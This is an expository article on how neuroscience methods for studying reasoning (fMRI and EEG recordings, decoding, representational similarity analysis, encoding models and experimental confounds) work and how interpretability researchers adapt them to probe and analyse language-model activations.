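# Neuroscience Methods for Studying Reasoning and Their Use in Interpreting Language Models

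## Reasoning, brain recordings and language-model activations

Reasoning is the process of reaching a conclusion from information one already has. Neuroscientists study it by recording brain activity while people solve problems and asking what information the recorded patterns carry. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask much the same about the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. Their field, interpretability, has taken several of its methods from neuroscience. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that one of its core techniques, training a simple classifier to read a variable out of a model's internal activity, is essentially one that brain imagers already had under another name.

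### Kinds of reasoning

Deductive reasoning draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. For example, if an oven's red light glows whenever the oven is on, and the light is dark, then the oven is off. In this form of argument, called modus tollens, "not P" follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q". The argument is valid whatever P and Q stand for, so experimenters can replace the oven example with nonsense words, or with a premise everybody knows to be false, without changing the logic.

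Inductive reasoning goes from examples to a rule that covers them, but the examples never fully determine which rule is correct. Suppose someone learns that a machine turns the list 5, 2, 8 into 8, 5, 2. The machine might sort numbers from largest to smallest, or it might move the last number to the front. Then the machine turns 1, 9, 4 into 9, 4, 1. This rules out moving the last number to the front, which would have given 4, 1, 9. Sorting fits both examples, though another list could still rule it out.

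Relational reasoning combines stated relations between things. The standard example is transitive inference: if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cora, then Ann is taller than Cora. Neither premise mentions both Ann and Cora, so the solver has to combine the two. Analogical reasoning applies the relation between one pair of things to another pair. In "glove is to hand as sock is to ___", the answer is "foot" because a glove covers a hand and a sock covers a foot, though a solver relying on association alone might well answer "shoe".

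These labels overlap. The problem about heights is also a valid deduction if we add the premise that "taller than" is transitive, and many psychologists treat analogy as a form of induction. The labels mostly describe what an experimenter's problems require, and it is an open question whether a brain or a model uses a separate mechanism for each kind.

### What brain recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue uses more energy and receives extra oxygenated blood, which the scanner can detect because blood with and without oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the signal peaks five to six seconds after the activity starts and returns to baseline after 12 to 15 seconds, and in most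 brain areas it changes by only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. A person who solves the problem about Ann and Cora in three seconds has finished before the signal peaks, so the signals from the separate steps of the inference overlap.

fMRI has better spatial resolution. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, commonly cubes 3 mm on a side, or 27 cubic millimetres. The neurophysiologist Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), gives an average density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, while *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives about 40,000 for humans. One voxel therefore contains roughly half a million to a million neurons. Logothetis also gives a larger figure, 5.5 million neurons in a voxel of 55 cubic millimetres, but his density implies only 1.1 to 1.7 million. The larger figure equals 55 times his count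 of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface. Stronger scanners can use voxels 1 to 2 mm on a side, but even the smallest of these contains tens of thousands of neurons.

Neurons send signals to one another as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. When Logothetis and others recorded from monkeys with electrodes and a scanner at the same time, the blood signal tracked the input to an area and the processing within it more than the spikes the area sent out. In some cases the blood response was just as strong with no spiking at all. The signal can also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition, and shifts of attention affect it strongly. Logothetis describes an example from an area that processes visual motion. After people had watched something move steadily in one direction, the area responded more to a stationary image, and researchers took this as direct evidence of neurons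 tuned to direction. But the stationary image also seemed to move, and this illusion draws attention. When a later study kept people's attention equally busy in both conditions, the difference vanished.

Electroencephalography (EEG) has roughly the opposite strengths. It records voltages at the scalp, which follow neural activity within milliseconds, so an experimenter can tell whether a response to the word "not" comes before or after a response to the end of the sentence. But EEG can usually locate activity only to within centimetres at best, because each electrode picks up the summed activity of very large populations of neurons, blurred by the skull, and many different arrangements of sources would produce the same voltages. The review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2022) covers attempts to get precision in both time and location by recording the two signals together.

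Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of this. They also work at the scale of milliseconds, and Logothetis distinguishes signals at three distances from the tip: spikes of single neurons right beside it, the combined spiking of small groups of neurons within 100 to 300 micrometres, and slower voltage changes from the population within 0.5 to 3 mm. However, an electrode samples only a tiny part of the brain and detects large, active cells more readily. In humans, surgeons implant electrodes for medical reasons, most often to locate the source of epileptic seizures, so the recording sites depend on the patient's condition. Most of the evidence below on human reasoning therefore comes from fMRI and EEG.

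### How a language model turns a prompt into activations

Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers learned in training. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is usually called the residual stream. Components in every layer take their input from it and add their output back to it.

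Those components are of two types. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's vector. This lets context change the vector. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Some heads have recognisable functions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads that link verbs to their direct objects, and pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns, so that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, a new A makes B more likely.

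The other type is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Its units are the closest thing in a transformer to neurons. In the simplest version, an MLP neuron takes the current vector h, computes a = f(w·h + b), where the weights w and the offset b come from training and f is a fixed nonlinear function, and then adds a times an output vector of its own to the stream. The number a is the neuron's activation for that input. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this to the vector h_i at position i:

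- h_i becomes h_i plus the outputs of all the attention heads, each computed from h_1 to h_i
- the new h_i becomes h_i plus the output of the MLP, computed from h_i alone

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

An experimenter who gives the model a prompt of 50 tokens gets a grid of vectors, one for each token at each layer, plus the activations of every head and neuron. In brain imaging, a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, but here the experimenter can read each number exactly, change any of them and rerun the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five small models with two to four billion learned parameters. Even these had between 234 and 1,188 attention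 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

Neurons in a language model are hard to understand even with full access to them. Keller and Eisenmann report an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each neuron in the much older GPT-2. The descriptions matched the behaviour of somewhat more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that ideally correspond to one concept each.

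A language model that answers a reasoning problem immediately must do all the computation for the first word of its answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model has extra training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later passes can use the results it has written down, and harder problems can get more passes. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a reasoning model might first write that Dallas is in Texas. But models can also do some multi-step inference without writing the steps down. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's direct answer to this question, they found features for Texas active between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Written steps give experimenters more positions at which to record activations, and experimenters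 must choose which of these to compare with a person's silent thinking.

### Representations, circuits and three questions

Both fields call certain patterns of activity representations, but they mean different things by the word. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the meanings into three levels. In the loosest usage, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later stages could use, or both. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain all the information needed to identify an object, but extracting the identity takes a lot of further processing. The strictest usage requires the system to actually use the state,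 meaning that the state affects what happens downstream.

Here "representation" loosely means a pattern of activity, in a brain or a model, that carries information about something. This definition leaves open whether the system uses the pattern, which is helpful because showing that it does requires different evidence from showing that the pattern carries information.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. How specific a circuit appears to its task, and how consistent it appears across examples, depends on which components are used. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks and disabled them by setting their activations to zero. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits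 did, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task but varied far more between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and blocks.

With these terms, we can ask three questions about any brain area or model layer: whether a piece of information is present there, whether the system uses it, and by what computation. In the example of Ann, Bea and Cora, suppose a classifier can tell from a model's middle layers who is tallest. The information is then present in those layers. If changing those activations to indicate Cora makes the model answer "Cora", the model uses the information. These results don't show how the model arrived at the order. It may have placed all three on something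 like a line, chained the two premises one after the other, or simply picked the person whom the prompt never describes as shorter. All three methods give the right answer here, but they would give different answers on other problems.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, collect cases from brains and networks in which the answer to one of these questions suggests a wrong answer to the next. For instance, the category of a seen object can be read from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. These cases are a reason for caution about a result that Keller and Eisenmann describe, in which a classifier read whether statements were true or false from layer 12 of a small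 Llama model with 94 per cent accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model is determining whether a statement is true. The classifier's accuracy shows that the information is present, but one would have to intervene on that information to learn whether it affects the model's answers.

Interventions can also mislead. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their song, yet the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the disrupted song was little evidence of what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues note that the opposite problem can occur in language models, where later components partly compensate for a disabled attention head and can hide its contribution.

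To identify the computation, researchers need rival accounts that predict different results. Hu and colleagues' example is a region in each half of the mouse brain that is active while the animal waits to make a planned movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to what it would have been without the interruption, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. That pattern fits two partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other. Few single studies distinguish between rival accounts this clearly. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues that strong evidence for a representation requires combining several studies.

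### Why researchers look to the brain

A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and far more possible combinations of them, so anyone searching for the parts that do the reasoning needs some idea of what to look for. Brains are the other systems known to solve reasoning problems, and decades of research have produced proposals about how they do it. One proposal is that the brain areas that process language are largely separate from those that become more active as a task gets harder. Researchers can turn such a proposal into a hypothesis about a model and test it. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write that neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but understood what the parts do only after theorists had proposed the steps involved. On this view, researchers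 can use a theory of the steps, whatever its source, to work out what each component they have located might do. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, likewise predicts that frameworks from cognitive science will guide efforts to understand language models, and that findings about models will inform theories of human reasoning.

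## How decoding, similarity analysis and encoding models work

Decoding, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and encoding models all start from a table with one row per problem and one column per voxel or electrode. Each row holds the pattern of activity that the problem evoked. Experimenters can build the same kind of table for a language model by giving it the problems as prompts and recording its activations at one layer and one token position. A decoder predicts a property of the problem from its row, while an encoding model predicts each column from properties of the problems. In RSA, researchers compare the rows to find which problems produce similar patterns.

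### Decoding and probing

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a brain area carries information about whether an argument is valid. She scans someone reading 60 valid and 60 invalid arguments and fits a linear classifier to the area's activity patterns. The classifier multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "valid" if the total is above some threshold. Neuroscientists call this decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis. With 119 or more voxels, some set of weights will almost always separate the 120 patterns perfectly, even if the experimenter assigned the labels by tossing a coin. High accuracy on the patterns used to fit the classifier is therefore not evidence that the area carries the information, so she has to test the classifier on new patterns.

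Cross-validation lets her use every pattern for both training and testing, though never at the same time. She holds out part of the data, fits the classifier to the rest, tests it on the held-out part, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. With fMRI she would normally hold out a whole run (one continuous stretch of scanning), because trials in the same run share slow drifts in the signal. *Role of the Default Mode Network in Cognitive Transitions*, for instance, trained a classifier on two runs to tell which of two tasks a person was about to do, and tested it on the third. For each of the 15 pairs of tasks, it averaged the accuracy over the three possible test runs and subtracted the 50 per cent expected by chance.

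Chance accuracy is not always 50 per cent. If a study uses ten valid and ten invalid arguments and holds out one at a time, the training set for each valid argument contains nine valid and ten invalid ones. If the patterns carry no information, a classifier that falls back on the more common label will wrongly output "invalid". It will make the equivalent mistake on each invalid argument and score 0 per cent overall. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, attribute both inflated and below-chance accuracies to traditional designs that don't suit cross-validation. They recommend running the identical analysis on other data, such as the design variables or simulated data. If a classifier can predict validity from the order of the trials alone, its success on the brain data is suspect.

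Another check is to shuffle the labels many times and rerun the analysis each time. *Decoding the future from past experience* did this 10,000 times for a classifier that read people's predictions from early visual cortex, and accuracy with shuffled labels averaged about 50 per cent. The real accuracy was above the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled accuracies in 2 of 12 people before they practised the task and in 10 of 12 afterwards.

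Accuracy above chance means that some weighted sum of the area's voxels carries information about validity. But accuracy is a poor measure of how much information about validity the area carries, because it also depends on noise, the number of trials and how the relevant neurons are spread over voxels. If every voxel contains equal numbers of neurons that respond more to valid arguments and neurons that respond more to invalid ones, their signals can cancel and leave nothing to decode.

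An experimenter with no particular area in mind can use a searchlight. She decodes from the voxels in a small sphere, records the accuracy at the sphere's centre, and repeats this across the whole brain to make a map. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* used a radius of four voxels, or up to 257 voxels per sphere. Since there are tens of thousands of spheres, some will reach high accuracy by chance, and she has to correct for this. The map can also make an informative area look larger than it is, because a single informative voxel can raise the accuracy of every sphere that contains it.

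The classifier's weights don't reliably show where the information is either. Suppose one voxel carries a signal about validity plus noise, and its neighbour carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second voxel from the first, so it gives a large weight to a voxel with no information about validity.

Interpretability researchers call the same procedure probing. The truth classifier that Keller and Eisenmann describe was a probe on layer 12. A researcher fits a probe to the activations from some prompts and tests it on others. If she repeats this for every layer or attention head, she gets something like a searchlight map. Unlike brain recordings, a model's activations are essentially the same every time it processes the same prompt. There is no measurement noise, and she can collect tens of thousands of patterns instead of 120. But because repetitions are nearly identical,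 testing a probe on held-out repetitions of a prompt doesn't show whether it generalizes, and testing it on held-out prompts is weak evidence if they all come from one template. A probe with 99 per cent accuracy on new words in "if the X is on, the Y is on" might fail on a differently structured sentence.

### Training on one condition and testing on another

A decoder's accuracy doesn't show how an area arranges the information. To see why this matters, suppose a person reads two statements. Let a be +1 if the first statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let b be the same for the second. The product ab is then +1 when the statements have the same truth value and −1 when they differ. Now imagine an area with three voxels whose activities are a, b and k·ab, where the number k sets how strongly the third voxel responds to the match. There are four possible patterns:

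| a | b | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, k) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −k) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −k) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, k) |

If k is 0, the four patterns are the corners of a flat square, with the two matching cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates one diagonal from the other, so a linear decoder cannot read whether a equals b. This is the exclusive-or problem, or XOR. For any k above 0, the decoder can read the answer from the sign of the third voxel. (A nonlinear decoder could succeed even at k = 0 by multiplying the first two voxels, but then the decoder would be doing the comparison. This is a good reason to stick with linear decoders and probes.)

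The variable a is easy to decode for any k because the first voxel equals a. But suppose the experimenter trains a decoder for a only on cases where b is +1. The two training patterns are then (1, 1, k) and (−1, 1, −k). If the noise is the same in every voxel, the standard linear classifiers set their weights in proportion to the difference between these patterns, and so in proportion to (1, 0, k). The decoder therefore scores a new pattern by adding the first voxel to k times the third, and it predicts a = +1 when the score is positive.

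Now she tests the decoder on the pattern for a = +1 and b = −1, which is (1, −1, −k). The score is 1 − k². At k = 0.5 this is 0.75, so the decoder is right. At k = 2 it is −3, so the decoder wrongly outputs a = −1. The other test pattern gets the opposite score, k² − 1, so both answers are right when k is below 1 and wrong when k is above 1. This happens because the third voxel equals k·a in training, where b is +1, but −k·a in the test, where b is −1. A decoder that learned to rely heavily on that voxel will therefore output the wrong value of a in the test.

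With real recordings the scores vary. If each voxel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there is plenty of training data, then at k = 0.5 a decoder trained where b is +1 gets about 87 per cent of new cases right in that condition and 75 per cent where b is −1. At k = 2, accuracy rises to about 99 per cent in the training condition but falls to 9 per cent where b is −1.

Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, call a variable's format "abstract" if a decoder generalises in this way. When k is small, changing a from −1 to +1 moves the activity in nearly the same direction whatever b is. A later area could then read a with one fixed set of weights, even for a new combination of a and b. But the test covers only the conditions that the experimenter varied,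 so a decoder that generalises across b may not generalise across topics or wordings.

Fascianelli and colleagues applied the test to two monkeys that had to repeat or change their last choice depending on which of four cues they saw. The monkeys were equally accurate. In one monkey, a decoder could read the rule ("stay" or "shift") from prefrontal activity while the cue was on the screen, but it did not generalise, whereas a decoder for the cue's shape did. In the other monkey, the rule decoder generalised and the shape decoder did not. The monkeys' reaction times also differed, which suggests that one was treating the cues more as individual images and the other was grouping them by rule. Two monkeys are too few to establish a general pattern, but the study illustrates how the test can detect a difference that ordinary decoding would miss, since ordinary decoding would have found the rule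 in both.

They also measured how many groupings of the conditions a linear decoder can read. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the average decoding accuracy over all 35 is called the shattering dimensionality. The worked example has only three divisions, by a, by b and by match. A linear decoder cannot read the match division at k = 0. Raising k makes it readable but reduces how well a and b generalise.

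Real neurons show something close to this trade-off. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys as they learned that a colour and a shape together predicted a reward by an XOR rule. Early on, decoders could read colour, shape and the XOR combination. Later, colour and shape became harder to decode while the combination did not. The researchers compared this with two simulated populations. In one, neurons responded to colour, shape and the combination at random and with equal strength on average, which corresponds to k = 1, and generalisation was at chance. In the other they responded strongly only to the combination, as if k were very large. There the combination generalised perfectly, and colour and shape fell below chance, as the formula predicts. (A decoder for the match, trained where b is +1,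 sees the same two patterns as a decoder for a and ends up with the same weights. It therefore succeeds when the decoder for a fails.)

Below-chance accuracy usually points to a design flaw in ordinary cross-validation, but it can be a finding when a classifier is tested across conditions. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a classifier to read whether a player in a pursuit task was on the left or right of the screen. The same classifier was 73 per cent accurate for the prey the player was chasing and 32 per cent accurate for the prey the player was ignoring. Both results were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, and the researchers concluded that the hippocampus encoded the ignored prey's position along the same axis in reverse.

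Generalisation at chance is harder to interpret. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review an experiment in which people either watched or performed the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Classifiers using activity from one parietal region could tell the gestures apart within each condition, but failed when trained on one condition and tested on the other, which suggested separate codes for seeing and doing. A later study with a better way of choosing voxels did find generalisation in that region. In another study, a classifier trained on imagined actions worked on performed ones, but one trained on performed actions did not work on imagined ones. Kaplan and colleagues treat this asymmetry as unresolved. One possible explanation is that performing an action adds strong signals from touch and movement. A classifier trained on performed actions would rely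 on these signals, which imagined actions lack.

Training and test conditions can also be different moments in time. *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* describes training a classifier on the signal at one moment after a stimulus and testing it at others, to see how long the same code lasts. With a language model, a researcher can train a classifier at one layer or token position and test it at others. She can also train and test on different kinds of input, for example by training a truth probe on affirmative statements and testing it on negated ones.

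### Representational similarity analysis

In RSA, researchers compute the dissimilarity between the activity patterns for every pair of problems and collect the results in a matrix. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists several measures. The simplest is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together across voxels, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones.

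For example, suppose problems A and B have two premises each, and C and D have three. A and C are about height, and B and D are about age. The patterns in four voxels are A = (3, 1, −1, −3), B = (1, 3, −3, −1), C = (−1, −3, 3, 1) and D = (−3, −1, 1, 3). Each pattern has an average of zero and squares that add up to 20, so the correlation between two patterns is the sum of their voxel-by-voxel products divided by 20. For A and B this is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/20 = 0.6, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Four problems give six pairs. The table also has made-up values for one layer of a language model, and a third matrix, not based on recordings, with 0 for pairs that have the same number of premises and 1 for the rest.

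| Pair | Brain area | Model layer | Number of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A–C | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A–D | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B–C | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B–D | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C–D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The correlation between the brain area's column and the model layer's column is 0.96. We can compare them even though one system has four voxels and the other might have 4,000 units, because the comparison uses only the dissimilarities. However, the last column, for problem length, correlates with the brain area at 0.97, while a matrix for topic, with 0 for pairs about the same thing, correlates at −0.28. So the brain area and the model may have nothing in common beyond distinguishing short problems from long ones. Nili and colleagues point out that explaining some of a region's structure is a very weak test of a model, since many different models can do it, and that progress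 depends on comparing several.

They also advise against relying too much on the sizes of the dissimilarities, since the blood signal may distort them. Researchers therefore often correlate the ranks. The choice of rank correlation can change which model appears to fit best. In simulated data where they knew the true model, Spearman's correlation, a common choice, ranked two crude category models above it because those models predicted many ties. A version of Kendall's correlation ranked the true model first.

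Researchers use a permutation test to find out whether luck could produce a correlation. They relabel the problems in one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and compute the correlation again. They can't shuffle the six values individually, because every problem appears in three of them. The four problems in the example have 24 possible orderings. Four of these give a correlation of exactly 0.96, and none gives a higher one. The ties occur because some relabellings, such as swapping A with B and C with D at the same time, leave the brain matrix unchanged. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 0.17, so the correlation of 0.96 is not significant. This is why Nili and colleagues want at least seven problems for this test. Their software requires 20, because they had not validated the procedure for very small numbers of problems. With larger sets, researchers draw relabellings at random. *Computational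 mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* used 5,000 relabellings and computed p as (the number that gave at least as high a correlation as the original, plus 1) divided by 5,001.

That test applies only to the people and problems in the experiment. To generalise further, researchers have to estimate how much the result would vary with other people and problems. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, showed that the obvious way of resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times, and derived a correction.

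Noise also inflates dissimilarities. Two recordings of the same pattern differ slightly, so an ordinary distance between them is above zero even though the true distance is zero. Cross-validation helps correct this bias. If x₁ and y₁ are the patterns for two problems in one run, and x₂ and y₂ are the patterns for the same problems in another run, then (x₁ − y₁)·(x₂ − y₂) estimates their squared distance. The noise in the two runs is independent, so it averages out, and the estimate is sometimes negative when the true patterns are identical.

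Raw RSA correlations can be very small. In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG while 45 people solved Sudoku-like puzzles, and the average correlation with a matrix of puzzle complexity peaked at 0.037. A low correlation might mean that the model is bad or that the recordings are noisy. To distinguish these, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the score that the true model would reach given the noise. They correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which gives a lower bound because that average still contains noise. Including the person in the average gives an upper bound, because their own noise is then on both sides of the correlation. If the bounds are 0.30 and 0.40, a model at 0.35 fits about as well as any model could, while a model at 0.10 leaves most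 of the structure unexplained. Researchers have to estimate the ceiling for each region, and with EEG for each moment, because the noise differs. This method also treats real differences between people as noise, so averaging the two monkeys described above would have given a low ceiling even with perfect recordings.

RSA and decoding are closely related. Schütt and colleagues describe a linear decoder as showing a single projection of the geometry, whereas the full set of distances, once researchers have evened out the noise, captures what any linear projection could show. In the (a, b, k·ab) example, the distances show when a decoder for a generalises. The squared distance is 4 + 4k² between patterns that differ only in a, and 8 between patterns that differ in both a and b. The first is smaller exactly when k is below 1, which is also when the decoder generalises.

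### Encoding models and neural predictivity

An encoding model uses features of the problems to predict the activity of each voxel separately. The features can be simple, such as the number of premises or the presence of "not", or they can be the activations of a language model that processed the same text. The features form a table X, with one row per problem and one column per feature, and one voxel's responses to those problems form a list y. The model predicts y as Xw, where w is a list of weights, and the researcher has to find good weights.

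With a few hundred problems and several thousand features, there are endlessly many weights that fit the training data perfectly and most of them predict new data badly. Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights. It minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the charge. With only one feature x, this reduces to w = Σxy/(Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 20 and Σx² is 10, then w is 2 without a charge and 1 with λ = 10. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation within the training data, then predict the voxel's responses to held-out problems and correlate the predictions with the real ones. In *Family lexicon*, which used language models to predict brain responses to the names of people and places, there was little data for each participant. The researchers therefore held out two names at a time, went through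 every possible pair, and averaged the correlations.

That correlation must also be judged against a noise ceiling. Suppose two recordings of a voxel's responses to the same problems correlate at 0.36. If the noise is independent, even a perfect prediction of the true response would correlate with one recording at only √0.36 = 0.6. A model that reaches 0.3 therefore has a ceiling-normalised score of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. "Neural predictivity" usually refers to a score of this type. Squaring the correlations first would give 0.25 for the same result, so it matters which version a study uses. When the ceiling is close to zero, small errors in estimating it can greatly inflate the score, sometimes above 1, so researchers often leave such voxels out.

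High predictivity means that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce much of the voxel's response to new problems. The two systems may still organise the information differently, because the regression can enlarge some features and ignore others. Suppose two areas follow the worked example, with *k* = 0.5 in the first and *k* = 2 in the second. An encoding model can predict the second area perfectly from the first by multiplying the third feature by four, yet a decoder for *a* generalises in the first area and reverses in the second. RSA would also reveal the difference. Patterns that differ only in *a* or only in *b* have a squared distance of 5 in the first area and 20 in the second, while patterns that differ in both have a squared distance of 8 in each. The two matrices therefore correlate at −1, the lowest possible score.

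However, fitting weights is sometimes appropriate, because a voxel mixes the signals of hundreds of thousands of neurons and no one expects the same proportions among a language model's units. Encoding models also show which voxels the features predict, whereas RSA summarises a whole region. The same regression works inside a language model if y is the activation of one unit over many prompts and X describes the prompts. A researcher could use it to check whether a neuron's activation varies with the number of premises or just the length of the text. These activations have no measurement noise, so the noise ceiling is 1.

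### Confounds in reasoning experiments

These methods are sensitive to any consistent difference between conditions, including ones the experimenter isn't studying. Decoding accuracy therefore doesn't show which source of information the decoder used, which *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) calls a fundamental limitation of decoding. Reasoning experiments have this problem more than most. Valid and invalid arguments, for example, will probably differ in wording, in how long people take to respond and in which button they press. Training the decoder on one topic and testing it on another doesn't help if both topics contain the same difference.

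Wording is the easiest to deal with. A modus tollens argument contains the word "not" and other arguments may lack it, so a decoder for the form of an argument might just be detecting that word. An experimenter can avoid this by using the same words in both conditions. For example, if the second premise in the problem about Ann, Bea and Cora becomes "Cora is taller than Bea", it no longer follows that Ann is taller than Cora. Interpretability researchers call two such versions of a prompt a minimal pair, and also use them in attribution patching, a way of estimating which units affect the answer. Word order still differs, so it helps to also test the decoder on entirely different material. In *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, people judged themselves and others after seeing cue words, so a decoder might have picked up the look of the words.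 The researchers trained it to distinguish "Present Self" from "Past Self", and it could also tell "Mother" from "Queen". In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, each object stood for an operation such as swapping a figure's hat. The researchers randomised these pairings for each person, so a classifier that generalised across objects could not be relying on what they looked like.

A person's answer is a harder confound to control for, because it depends on their reasoning. If people press the left button for "valid" and the right for "invalid", a decoder for validity may be detecting the planned movement. Experimenters can swap the buttons halfway through, or reveal which button means what only after the person has had time to solve the problem. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* instead repeated its analysis 100 times on random subsets of trials in which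 the direction of the response and the task rule were balanced. The same problem arises at the last token of a language model's prompt, where the activations have to carry information about the next word. A probe for validity there may only be detecting an upcoming "yes". Researchers can separate the two by asking, in half of the prompts, whether the conclusion follows and, in the other half, whether it fails to follow.

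Even tiny eye movements can confound a decoding study. Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity outside the head with millisecond timing. People saw a striped pattern at one of three angles and kept it in mind for eight seconds. A classifier could decode the angle throughout, with about 37 per cent accuracy where chance was 33.3 per cent. But people's gaze had also shifted along the stripes, by 0.23 degrees on average, and a classifier given only the gaze positions produced a very similar result, though it was only marginally significant. Eye movements can affect the recordings because they produce magnetic signals and change what falls on the retina. The researchers had already used a standard method to remove eye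 movements from the recordings, but it was not enough. When they trained the decoder on separate blocks, in which people watched such patterns while attending to a central dot, they could decode the remembered angle for only about a second.

Even when people are told not to move their eyes, small eye movements can carry the information being decoded. In *Geometry of visuospatial working memory information in miniature gaze patterns*, Linde-Domingo and Spitzer (2023) gave 41 people live feedback whenever they looked away, yet gaze shifts of less than one degree still reflected the orientation they were remembering. The risk is probably higher in reasoning studies, since people look back and forth between premises. Robinson and colleagues made their puzzles small enough to see without large eye movements. Experimenters who use sentences can show the words one at a time in the same place, record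 gaze, and run the same decoder on the gaze data. In language models, token position and prompt length can similarly reveal the condition, so researchers should keep both equal across conditions.

A person who thinks for longer produces a larger total blood signal, so response time directly affects fMRI. Traditional analyses often remove this confound by averaging over people. If one person is slower on valid arguments and another on invalid ones, their differences in activity point in opposite directions and cancel. But as Woolgar, Golland and Bode explain, decoding accuracy measures how well the conditions can be told apart, not which one produced more activity. Decoding is therefore above chance for both people, and so is the group average. Experimenters have to match response times within each person, not just across the group, or include them in the analysis. In *Outcome contingency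 selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, the researchers removed response times from the signal and checked whether decoding got worse. They also tried to decode from the primary auditory cortex, where they expected to find nothing.

Statistical correction for a confound has to happen inside the cross-validation. *Family lexicon* controlled for the length of the names by estimating its effect on the signal from the training items and subtracting that effect from both the training and test items. Estimating the effect from all the data would have let the test items influence their own correction, which can push accuracy below chance. Even when done correctly, regression can't fully separate response time from reasoning. People take longer over some arguments because these require more reasoning, so subtracting everything that correlates with response time may also subtract some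 of the signal that reflects reasoning. The same problem applies to correcting for the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering, which is its counterpart to response time.

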